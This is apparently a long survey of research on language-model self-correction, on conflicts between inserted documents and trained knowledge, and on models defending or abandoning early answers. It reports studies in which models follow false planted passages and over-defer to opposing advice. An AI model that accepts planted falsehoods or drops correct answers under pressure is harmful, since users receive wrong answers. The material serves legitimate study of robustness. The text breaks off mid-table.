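A model can learn to delete its mistakes as well as remark on them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains a model on Sudoku to issue a command that specifies an earlier point in the text and a reason for returning there. The software then rolls the text back to that point and can insert a short summary of the failed branch, including the wrong move. The model needs to practice with these summaries during training, because otherwise it would have to continue from one without having seen any before.

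Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises every step of a failed trace, including the good ones. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a method called Intervention Training.

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. It compares its trace with a reference solution and finds the first wrong step.
3. It writes a single replacement for that step. The software discards replacements that contain the final answer.
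4. The model continues from the replacement, up to 32 times. The example goes into the training set only if at least one continuation succeeds.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model the good steps and the replacement, but not the continuation. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times each.

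| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.07% |
| The start of the problem | 40 | 0.10% |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| A replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

The paper describes the rise from 0.07% to 1.56% as a 22-fold improvement, but its success rates don't match its counts of problems solved. If the model had 32 attempts at each problem, solving 29 of the 334 would require a success rate of at least 0.27%, not 0.07%. The count of problems solved is the safer comparison, and by that measure the reference solution made most of the difference. The model solved only 7 more problems when it had to find its own mistake than when it started again.

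The reference solution is needed only during training. After both training stages, the model's accuracy rose by about 14 points on a set of olympiad problems and by nearly 10 points on average across four sets.

The training examples never contain the mistake, so they teach the model to avoid errors more than to notice them. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) also leaves both the mistake and its correction out of its finished examples. Its software cuts a failed trace back to the last useful paragraph, inserts a hint and lets the model continue. Training on such examples may well be the best way to raise first-time accuracy, but it gives the model no practice in correcting itself, so it is unlikely to reduce the blind spot.

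### Measured rates for reasoning models

Two studies from 2026 let us calculate $b$ and $c$ for models that already reason before answering. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested two Gemini models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), and Zhang tested smaller open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). In the table, SAT problems involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions, and Corr2Cause has questions about cause and effect.

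| Model | Task | Before | $b$ | $c$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48% | 86.1% |
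| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 27% | 71.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27% | 92.2% |

Except on Humanity's Last Exam, $b$ is far below Gemini 1.5 Flash's 30%. The results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus show the effect of starting accuracy. Its rates on Corr2Cause and GSM8K are nearly the same, but it gained 7 points on Corr2Cause and lost slightly on GSM8K, where it started above its break-even accuracy of 91.5%.

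The gains reported for the open models may be overstated. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens in 650 of 1,319 first attempts, so some repairs may come from a second chance to finish. Zhang's records are also incomplete for most of the other models. The biggest gain on GSM8K was from 17.4% to 43.0%, for Llama-3.1-8B. Its first score is suspiciously low, since Tsui found that the model solved 65% of GSM8K problems even with an error in the question.

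Self-checking helped most clearly on SAT problems, where values that satisfy a formula are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the BBEH tasks, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65). Where no answer is clearly right, a model may revise without good reason. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

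Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that checking their own work did not help reasoning models on MalAlgoQA, where the task is to pick the line of reasoning that leads to a given answer to a mathematics question. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. People doing the same task improved from 83% to 88% on average. Tao and colleagues argue that a second pass without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. The SAT results count against this as a general rule. A formula already determines which values satisfy it, but a model still has to check them, and a second pass gives it a chance to do so.

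A model can also detect a mistake and still fail to correct it. On MalAlgoQA, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could tell to some extent which were wrong. But when Tao and colleagues told them that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time and GPT-4o only 33%, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining options. Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many constraints, models received a description of each error. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 only 19%. Switching reasoning on lowered the rate for some models, which the paper attributes to their persisting with a wrong approach.

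Since the risk differs from question to question, a developer might request a check only where it looks likely to help. Zhang trained classifiers to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, checking every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, while checking only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, though, a classifier blocked checks that would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%. Changing the prompt is a cruder way to control checking. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that changing it to make a model better at fixing wrong answers tends to make the model worse at keeping right ones.

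### Forcing a model to think for longer

A request to check can be as short as one word. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then controlled the length of its thinking with a method called *budget forcing*. When the model tries to end its trace, the software suppresses the end marker and appends "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end marker itself. Repeatedly appending "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems out of 30.

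*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found no consistent benefit from adding "Wait", which sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems the answer hardly changed, and the models often repeated what they had already written. The paper also explains why longer thinking can look more helpful than it is. Cutting a trace short lowers accuracy, so a graph of accuracy against the length limit will rise even if thinking past the model's natural stopping point adds nothing.

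This can be reconciled with the large gains from "Wait" in Tsui's experiments. Every trace in those experiments contained an error, so they measured something like $c$ but not $b$, as there were no right answers to spoil. Budget forcing inserts "Wait" whether the answer is right or wrong. The errors are also the model's own, which are harder to fix than planted ones, and they remain after any checking the model did unprompted.

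### A second look or a second attempt

Asking a model to check its work means generating at least one more answer, which the developer could instead use for a fresh attempt. Tao and colleagues compared the two by having five models answer each question again, either with or without their first answer in view, and repeated the whole test ten times. Across the five models and two tasks with definite answers, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other two, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seeing the first answer lowered the model's score on MalAlgoQA from 82.9% to 80.9% and raised it on questions about the order of events from 53.0% to 54.8%, although the paper's text says that no model gained significantly.

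When the models guessed the star rating behind a film review, all five had squared errors 8% to 29% larger if they could see their first answer and were asked to agree or disagree with it. Telling them to revise only if they found a specific error made the increase smaller but didn't eliminate it.

Several fresh attempts are more useful than one, because the software can take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this voting method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. When both methods used nine responses per question, voting scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the debate scored 83.0%.

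Training can reverse that result. When Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe model generated 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts raised its accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 solutions as first attempts and the other half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

These comparisons all involve a complete second answer, so they apply to "Wait" only indirectly. Adding "Wait" takes less compute than a fresh attempt because the model continues from the trace it has already written, but this also means it can't discard a bad start. A fair test would give voting and "Wait" the same number of tokens on the same model, and count both the wrong answers fixed and the right answers lost.

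## When inserted evidence contradicts what the model learned in training, which wins?

A model usually follows a clear statement placed on its own before a question, even if the statement is false and contradicts what the model learned in training. The model is more likely to give its remembered answer when the passage is garbled or when other text in the prefix supports that answer, and an instruction about which source to trust can reverse the result. A contradiction between what a model learned in training (parametric knowledge) and what its context says (contextual knowledge) is called a *knowledge conflict*. Two well-known studies of such conflicts seem to disagree about which source models follow, mainly because they used different methods to create the contradicting passages.

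### Swapped names and freshly written passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took real passages that answered questions and used software to replace every mention of the answer with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

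The model was T5, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on questions paired with passages. They counted only questions that it answered correctly from the original passage. After training on Natural Questions, T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a collection based on news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues also define a memorisation ratio,

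$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute. The ratio leaves out replies that gave neither answer, and there were many of these.

When T5 gave a learned answer despite contrary evidence, the answer came mostly from its recent training. On new questions, $M_R$ was 27.1% when the answer had appeared in the Natural Questions training set and 1.5% when it had not. For answers that had appeared there, $M_R$ also rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest T5 to at least 50% in the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. Adding edited passages to the training set cut the 27.1% to 1.9%.

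In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used contradicting passages written from scratch. They first asked a model a question without giving it a document and had it write down the background to its answer. They then changed the answer and told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting the new one. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes its royal palace. The model being tested then chose between its remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

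Xie and colleagues tested the same eight models on both kinds of passage. The models tended to keep their remembered answers when software had swapped the names in the passage, and mostly gave them up when ChatGPT had written it. Swapping works badly because the rest of the sentence can still point to the original answer. For example, one edited sentence makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." This test is better evidence than a comparison between the two papers, because T5 differed from the chat models in training as well as in the passages it read.

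The models kept their remembered answer much more often when some of the text in the prefix supported it. The table gives $M_R$ on PopQA for different numbers of passages supporting and contradicting that answer.

| Model | None for, two against | One for, two against | One for, one against | Two for, two against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
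| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% |

GPT-4 kept its remembered answer about half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*. Their design may exaggerate it when there is one passage on each side, because the model itself had written the supporting passage earlier, and the researchers had discarded any that didn't lead the model back to the same answer. The opposing passages didn't have to pass a similar test.

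This matters for insertions because any reasoning the model has already written in favor of an answer is itself a supporting passage, so a document inserted after it is not the only evidence in the prefix.

Contrary evidence also needed more explanation than supporting evidence. When Xie and colleagues cut the contrary passage to its bare answer and left the supporting passage whole, ChatGPT's choice of the contrary answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way barely changed how often ChatGPT chose the remembered answer (43.9%, compared with 42.7% before). The effect of passage order varied by model. ChatGPT tended to follow the first passage, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B tended to follow the later one.

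Newer work mostly supports the point about fluent writing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they replaced a single contrary sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim, the share of answers that followed the claim rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), however, Llama 2 7B followed 53.7% of false statements about capital cities when each was a single sentence, but only 4.0% after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them as documents. Extra text can also change the result without adding any argument. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question, the rate at which one 2.8-billion-parameter model followed the claim rose from 29% to 93%.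 In another model family, the same filler lowered the rate by as much as 38.8 percentage points. A longer passage may therefore work partly by changing the layout of the prefix, and not only by being more convincing.

### Right documents and wrong documents

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models with both correct and incorrect documents, because a model could get a perfect score on a test with only false documents by ignoring them. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt that contained the answer. They then made altered copies of each excerpt, with errors that ranged from slight to absurd.

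| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern is informative. All six models followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were equally good at accepting corrections, yet GPT-4o accepted falsehoods twice as often. How readily a model accepts corrections is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists errors.

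A model's confidence in its own answer explains some of the difference between the two columns. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it was about 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Models are probably less confident in their wrong answers, which would make them more likely to accept a correction.

A model is also more likely to accept a small error in a document than a large one, although in medicine a small error can still do harm. In one example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg and rejected one that gave 300 mg.

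*ClashEval* also tests a simple way to choose between the document and what the model learned in training. The model answers once with the document and once without it. Software ranks each answer's confidence against that of other answers produced the same way, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. Comparing raw probabilities would favour the document, because confidence is almost always high when the model has one. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also increased how often GPT-4o stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

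### Before and after the model has answered

In most of these tests, the document comes before the model has said anything. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, also tested what happens afterwards, using five models and 450 PopQA questions. Each "document" was a single false sentence, for example one that named the wrong director for a film. There were three conditions:

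- *Document alone*: the false sentence, followed by the question.
- *Reported answer*: a single message that quotes the model's earlier answer ("You said…") before giving the false sentence and the question.
- *Earlier turn*: the question, then the model's own answer in the assistant role, then a user message that announces that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and repeats the question.

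The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. The last two columns give the earlier-turn results for the third of questions whose subjects have the least viewed Wikipedia pages and the third whose subjects have the most viewed.

| Model | Document alone | Reported answer | Earlier turn | Earlier turn, obscure subjects | Earlier turn, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
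| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The documents were all false, so a lower rate of following them is better. A drop from 99.1% to 85.1% means that Claude resisted more falsehoods. The experiment included no true corrections, so it didn't test whether Claude would have rejected those as often.

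Many of the answers the models gave up were also wrong. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, Claude 52.0% and DeepSeek 39.6%. DeepSeek adopted the document's answer in 53.4% of cases, and in another 25.5% it gave neither that answer nor its earlier one, for example by hedging.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the earlier-turn condition to the conflict between the model's own statement and the document. But this condition also announced that a new source disagrees, which might make the model more cautious even if it had never answered. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of this warning and *prior commitment*, meaning that the model has already stated an answer before the contrary evidence arrives. The reported-answer condition can't separate the two, since it lacks the announcement and also moves the answer out of the assistant role.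 A cleaner test would keep the user's final message the same and vary only whether the earlier answer is present. The next section covers how models defend an early answer over longer work.

**The effect of popularity.** Claude, GPT-5.5, Llama and DeepSeek all resisted more when the fact concerned a popular subject. To measure this, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model,

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = c + \beta \log(v + 1)$$

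where $p$ is the chance of following the document, $v$ the subject's monthly Wikipedia views and $c$ a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the *odds*, the chance of following divided by the chance of not following. For Claude, $\beta$ is −0.391. With natural logarithms, multiplying the page views by about 2.7 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.391} = 0.68$, a fall of 32%. A tenfold increase in views multiplies them by 0.41.

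Suppose Claude follows a false sentence about an obscure film 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1). It would then follow one about a film with ten times the views about 89% of the time (7.7 to 1), and one about a famous film with a hundred times the views about 76% of the time (3.1 to 1).

Popularity probably matters because training data contains more about popular subjects, so the model is more likely to answer correctly on its own. The regression doesn't control for whether the model's first answer was right. In the reported-answer condition, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. Much of its resistance therefore came on questions it had first answered correctly. In the same condition, the other four models showed no significant difference between the two cases, but most of them followed nearly every document.

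Gemini is a doubtful case. Its coefficient of −0.503 is the largest of the five, but its rate fell by only 1.5 points between obscure and popular subjects, and the effect was no longer significant when hedged answers counted as a separate outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues, who measured popularity by word frequency, found that more common country names went with more remembered answers in only 17 of their 31 models. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such link.

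The "three regimes" in the paper's title refer to a theory about what decides each kind of conflict. When the model is given only a document, the document's quality decides. Once the model's own answer is also in the prefix, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the task says which source to use, the instruction decides. The theory helps organise the results, but the study didn't test the first part because it never varied how the documents were written. For that part it relies on earlier papers, and it credits Longpre and colleagues with finding that seven models ignored the document about 47% of the time. The main results in Longpre and colleagues' paper contain no such average. The study's discussion of safety also gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, when that was its rate for obscure facts and the correct figure is 71.0%.

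### What the task asks for

The instructions had the largest effect in the five-model study. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata showed the same false sentence under two prompts. One told the model to answer only from the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and added that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the document when told to use it | Followed the document when told to use its own knowledge |
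|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

Gemini followed 96% of the false sentences even after giving its own answer. The second prompt shows that it could retrieve what it had learned, but by default it accepted the inserted sentence.

The second prompt named a source and also warned that the document might be wrong, so some of the effect may come from the warning. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because both are easy to add to a prompt. But a developer who knew which documents were wrong would leave them out, and adding the warning to every document may make a model reject true corrections too.

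In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that instructions work less well against a realistic passage. They identified answers that a model gave consistently across several versions of a question, then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one is that aliens made them at a dance party.

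When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with one that contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the ranking of the three conditions.

This looks inconsistent with GPT-5.5's 6.1%, but both the models and the documents differ. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence with a randomly chosen wrong name. The plausible contradictions in *Task Matters* were full passages from collections where a question can have more than one defensible answer, and *Task Matters* treated those answers as factually verified. A model that followed such a passage disobeyed the instruction, but what it said wasn't necessarily false. The 33.7% is therefore good evidence about whether models follow the instruction, but weaker evidence about whether they accept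 false claims.

Training can also draw a model away from the inserted evidence. When the task was to answer only from a passage, every model tested in *Task Matters* did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its training. The conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy a sentence. Repeating the passage, or asking for an explanation before the answer, made models rely more on the passage. This raised their scores on tasks that called for answers from the passage and lowered them on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge.

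Even a change in wording that gives no instruction can reverse the result. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false capital for a country, then prompted for the capital in five ways. With a plain question and answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned in training. With the opening "Of course, the capital of … is", it gave the learned capital 95.0% of the time. The models ran on raw text without chat role markers, which may make them more sensitive to wording than they are in normal use. Still, it is hard to tell from one prompt whether a model tends to favor inserted evidence or its training.

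### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Researchers have looked inside small models for the parts that determine whether a model follows the inserted evidence or its training. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has its own attention weights, and its output is a list of numbers that the model adds to its running state. The model computes the next token from that state.

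Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They measured how far each head pushed the model towards one city or the other:

$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's contribution to the running state, and each $u$ is the list of numbers the model uses to score the corresponding city as the next token. Yu and colleagues call a head an *in-context head* if $\Delta_h$ is positive, which means it pushes the model towards the city in the prompt, and a *memory head* if $\Delta_h$ is negative, which means it pushes the model towards the remembered city.

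They then multiplied the output of a single head by a constant and observed how the answers changed. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, the best constant for one memory head was −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution instead of just weakening it. With that constant, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered capital 4%, across 62,992 prompts. Getting the model to give the remembered capital was harder, and a head's effect didn't always carry over to other data.

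Jin and colleagues removed heads altogether by setting their output to zero. To choose which heads to remove, they ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy in which a placeholder replaced the false capital. They then swapped one head's activations from the copy into the normal run and measured how the probabilities of the two cities changed. If the false capital became less likely relative to the true one, the head had been pushing the model toward the false capital.

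They did this in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing the heads that worked against memory raised the average share of answers giving the remembered capital from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing those that worked against the context raised the share giving the capital in the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the heads they had found using capitals also changed answers about official languages and about which country or continent something is in. They didn't test whether the removal damaged the models' other abilities, which would matter in practice.

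In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer, given in the prompt, in 96% of cases. They also recorded what each attention head did. The heads with the strongest effect all attended to the word "Google", whichever answer they favoured. The "memory heads", which favoured "Apple", did so mostly by lowering the score of "Google", and did little to raise the score of "Apple". In this model, then, the remembered fact becomes more competitive when something stops the model from copying.

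Later evidence makes it less likely that heads divide simply into two kinds. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li, Chen and Tong, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), found heads that switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of changing several heads don't just add up. Role switching fits the large effects of wording, since heads with fixed roles could hardly explain why "Of course" reverses the answer. The studies agree more about where the conflict is settled. Jin and colleagues found the opposing heads in the middle and later layers, and Fouilhé and colleagues could read a clear preference from the running state only in the second half of the network.

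These findings all come from small open models and one-line facts. They show that a model can hold both answers at once and that a narrow change can affect which one wins, but they don't yet give developers a reliable way to control which answer the model gives.

### Increasing the document's influence

*Context-aware decoding*, a method from Shi and colleagues (2023), changes the balance without touching the heads. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the document in the prefix and once without it. It then scores each candidate token $y$ by

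$$\text{score}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\log p(y \mid \text{with document}) - \alpha \log p(y \mid \text{without document})$$

where $\alpha$ is zero or more and sets the strength of the adjustment. At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. The second term penalises tokens that the model would have chosen anyway, so the document's own contribution counts for more.

Suppose there are only two candidates and the document gives London as the capital of Poland. These probabilities are invented:

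| Candidate | Without the document | With the document | Score at $\alpha = 1$ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.97 | 0.11 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Warsaw's score is $2\log 0.60 - \log 0.95 = -0.97$, and London's is $2\log 0.40 - \log 0.05 = 1.16$. Raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total gives the last column. The ordinary model favours Warsaw, but the adjusted one strongly favours London, because the document raised London's probability eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40, and the formula amplifies that change. In this example, any $\alpha$ above about 0.16 puts London ahead. If the document doesn't change the probabilities, the formula gives the ordinary score.

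In comparisons by Jin and colleagues, this method made Llama 2 7B rely more on false statements about capitals in its prompt. With one-sentence statements, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 53.7% to 95.5%. With the same statements rewritten as documents, it rose from 4.0% to 70.6%. Because all the statements were false, this made the model's answers less accurate.

The formula increases the document's influence whether the document or the training data is right. This helps when the document has newer or better information than the training data, as with a change of prime minister. It does harm when the document is false and the model would have answered correctly, or when the user wants the model's own knowledge. It can also do harm when the document is irrelevant, because the formula amplifies any shift the document causes in the model's answer. That shift can be large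 even without the formula. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a single irrelevant passage, the model gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time.

The rates from *ClashEval* give a rough idea of how good the documents need to be. Consider only conflicts in which either the document or the model's own answer is right, and let $q$ be the share in which it is the document. A system that always follows the document is right with probability $q$. GPT-4o, left to choose, followed 90.3% of the right documents and kept 32.7% of its own right answers, so its accuracy would be

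$$0.903q + 0.327(1 - q)$$

Always following the document does better than letting the model choose only if $q$ is above 0.77. For Claude Opus, which kept 58.5% of its right answers, the threshold is 0.86. It is higher for models that are better at spotting false documents, because following every document makes them give up more right answers. These thresholds are probably too high for everyday use, since some of the errors in *ClashEval* were absurd and easy to reject. With subtler errors, letting the model choose would help less, but following a false document would still produce a wrong answer.

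## When do models revise an early answer, and when do they defend it?

A model tends to defend an early answer when that answer is still in the prefix and labelled as its own. It tends to give the answer up, often too easily, when somebody contradicts it. Over a longer task, a model can also finish with a wrong early answer because it never read the contrary evidence or couldn't work out what the evidence implied. *Entrenchment* means keeping or strengthening an early answer when the evidence received since does not justify it. Each cause of a wrong final answer calls for a different insertion.

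### Hiding the first answer

Experimenters can delete an earlier choice from a model's prefix, which they can't do with a person's memory. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to isolate how a first choice affects the final answer. They asked a model which of two figures was a city's latitude and recorded the probability it gave its answer. In a second turn, they gave it advice that they said came from another model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They had invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They left the model's first answer in the prefix in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

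This comes close to the controlled test that the five-model study of false documents lacked, because the final message is nearly the same in both versions. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first. The 12% is an estimate derived from the averages.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
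|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with it | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The effect is clearest in the row without advice, where the model received no new information and never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rise isn't justified here, because the model had answered without any working and the visible letter gave it no information it couldn't compute again. Some extra weight is reasonable for an answer at the end of a long calculation, since that answer summarises work the model would otherwise have to repeat.

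Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the effect. When they asked which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as the model's own, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it wasn't just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. The effect was also about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prefix, so it didn't arise because the model favoured anything in the prefix over what it had learned in training.

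The source of the answer did matter. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This agrees with Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own turn.

### Too much weight on criticism

The same experiment found the opposite fault as well. Bayes' rule says how far advice should move a belief. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

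$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

so it should keep its answer with less confidence. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule allows, on average. At that rate, the confidence in this example would fall to about 0.37 and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the model moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

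The prompt described some advisers as 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question. When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma still switched more than half the time after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%.

A model's bias toward an answer it can see partly cancels its overreaction to opposing advice. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer ended 0.09 too high if it could see the answer and 0.30 too low if it couldn't. Hiding an old answer is therefore risky when criticism of uncertain quality comes next in the prefix, because the model loses its main protection against bad advice.

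GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence. All these models are old, and choosing between two letters is very different from an agent's work. Still, the 2026 results on false documents were similar, in that most models followed a document less often once their own answer appeared in an earlier turn.

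### Predicting which way a belief will move

Kumaran and colleagues knew how far each belief should have moved because they had set the adviser's accuracy. For most real questions nobody knows that. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, get round the problem by looking at many questions together. A rational forecaster can't expect to become more confident later, because a forecaster who expected that should be more confident already. Its beliefs will change as it thinks, but the starting belief should not predict the direction. In symbols, if $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the later change, then

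$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

This is called the *martingale property*. To test it, the researchers fit a straight line through the changes,

$$\Delta b = M b + c + \text{error}$$

and call the slope $M$ the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, whatever the question.

Suppose a model gives these four forecasts, before and after reasoning:

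| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Question 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Question 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
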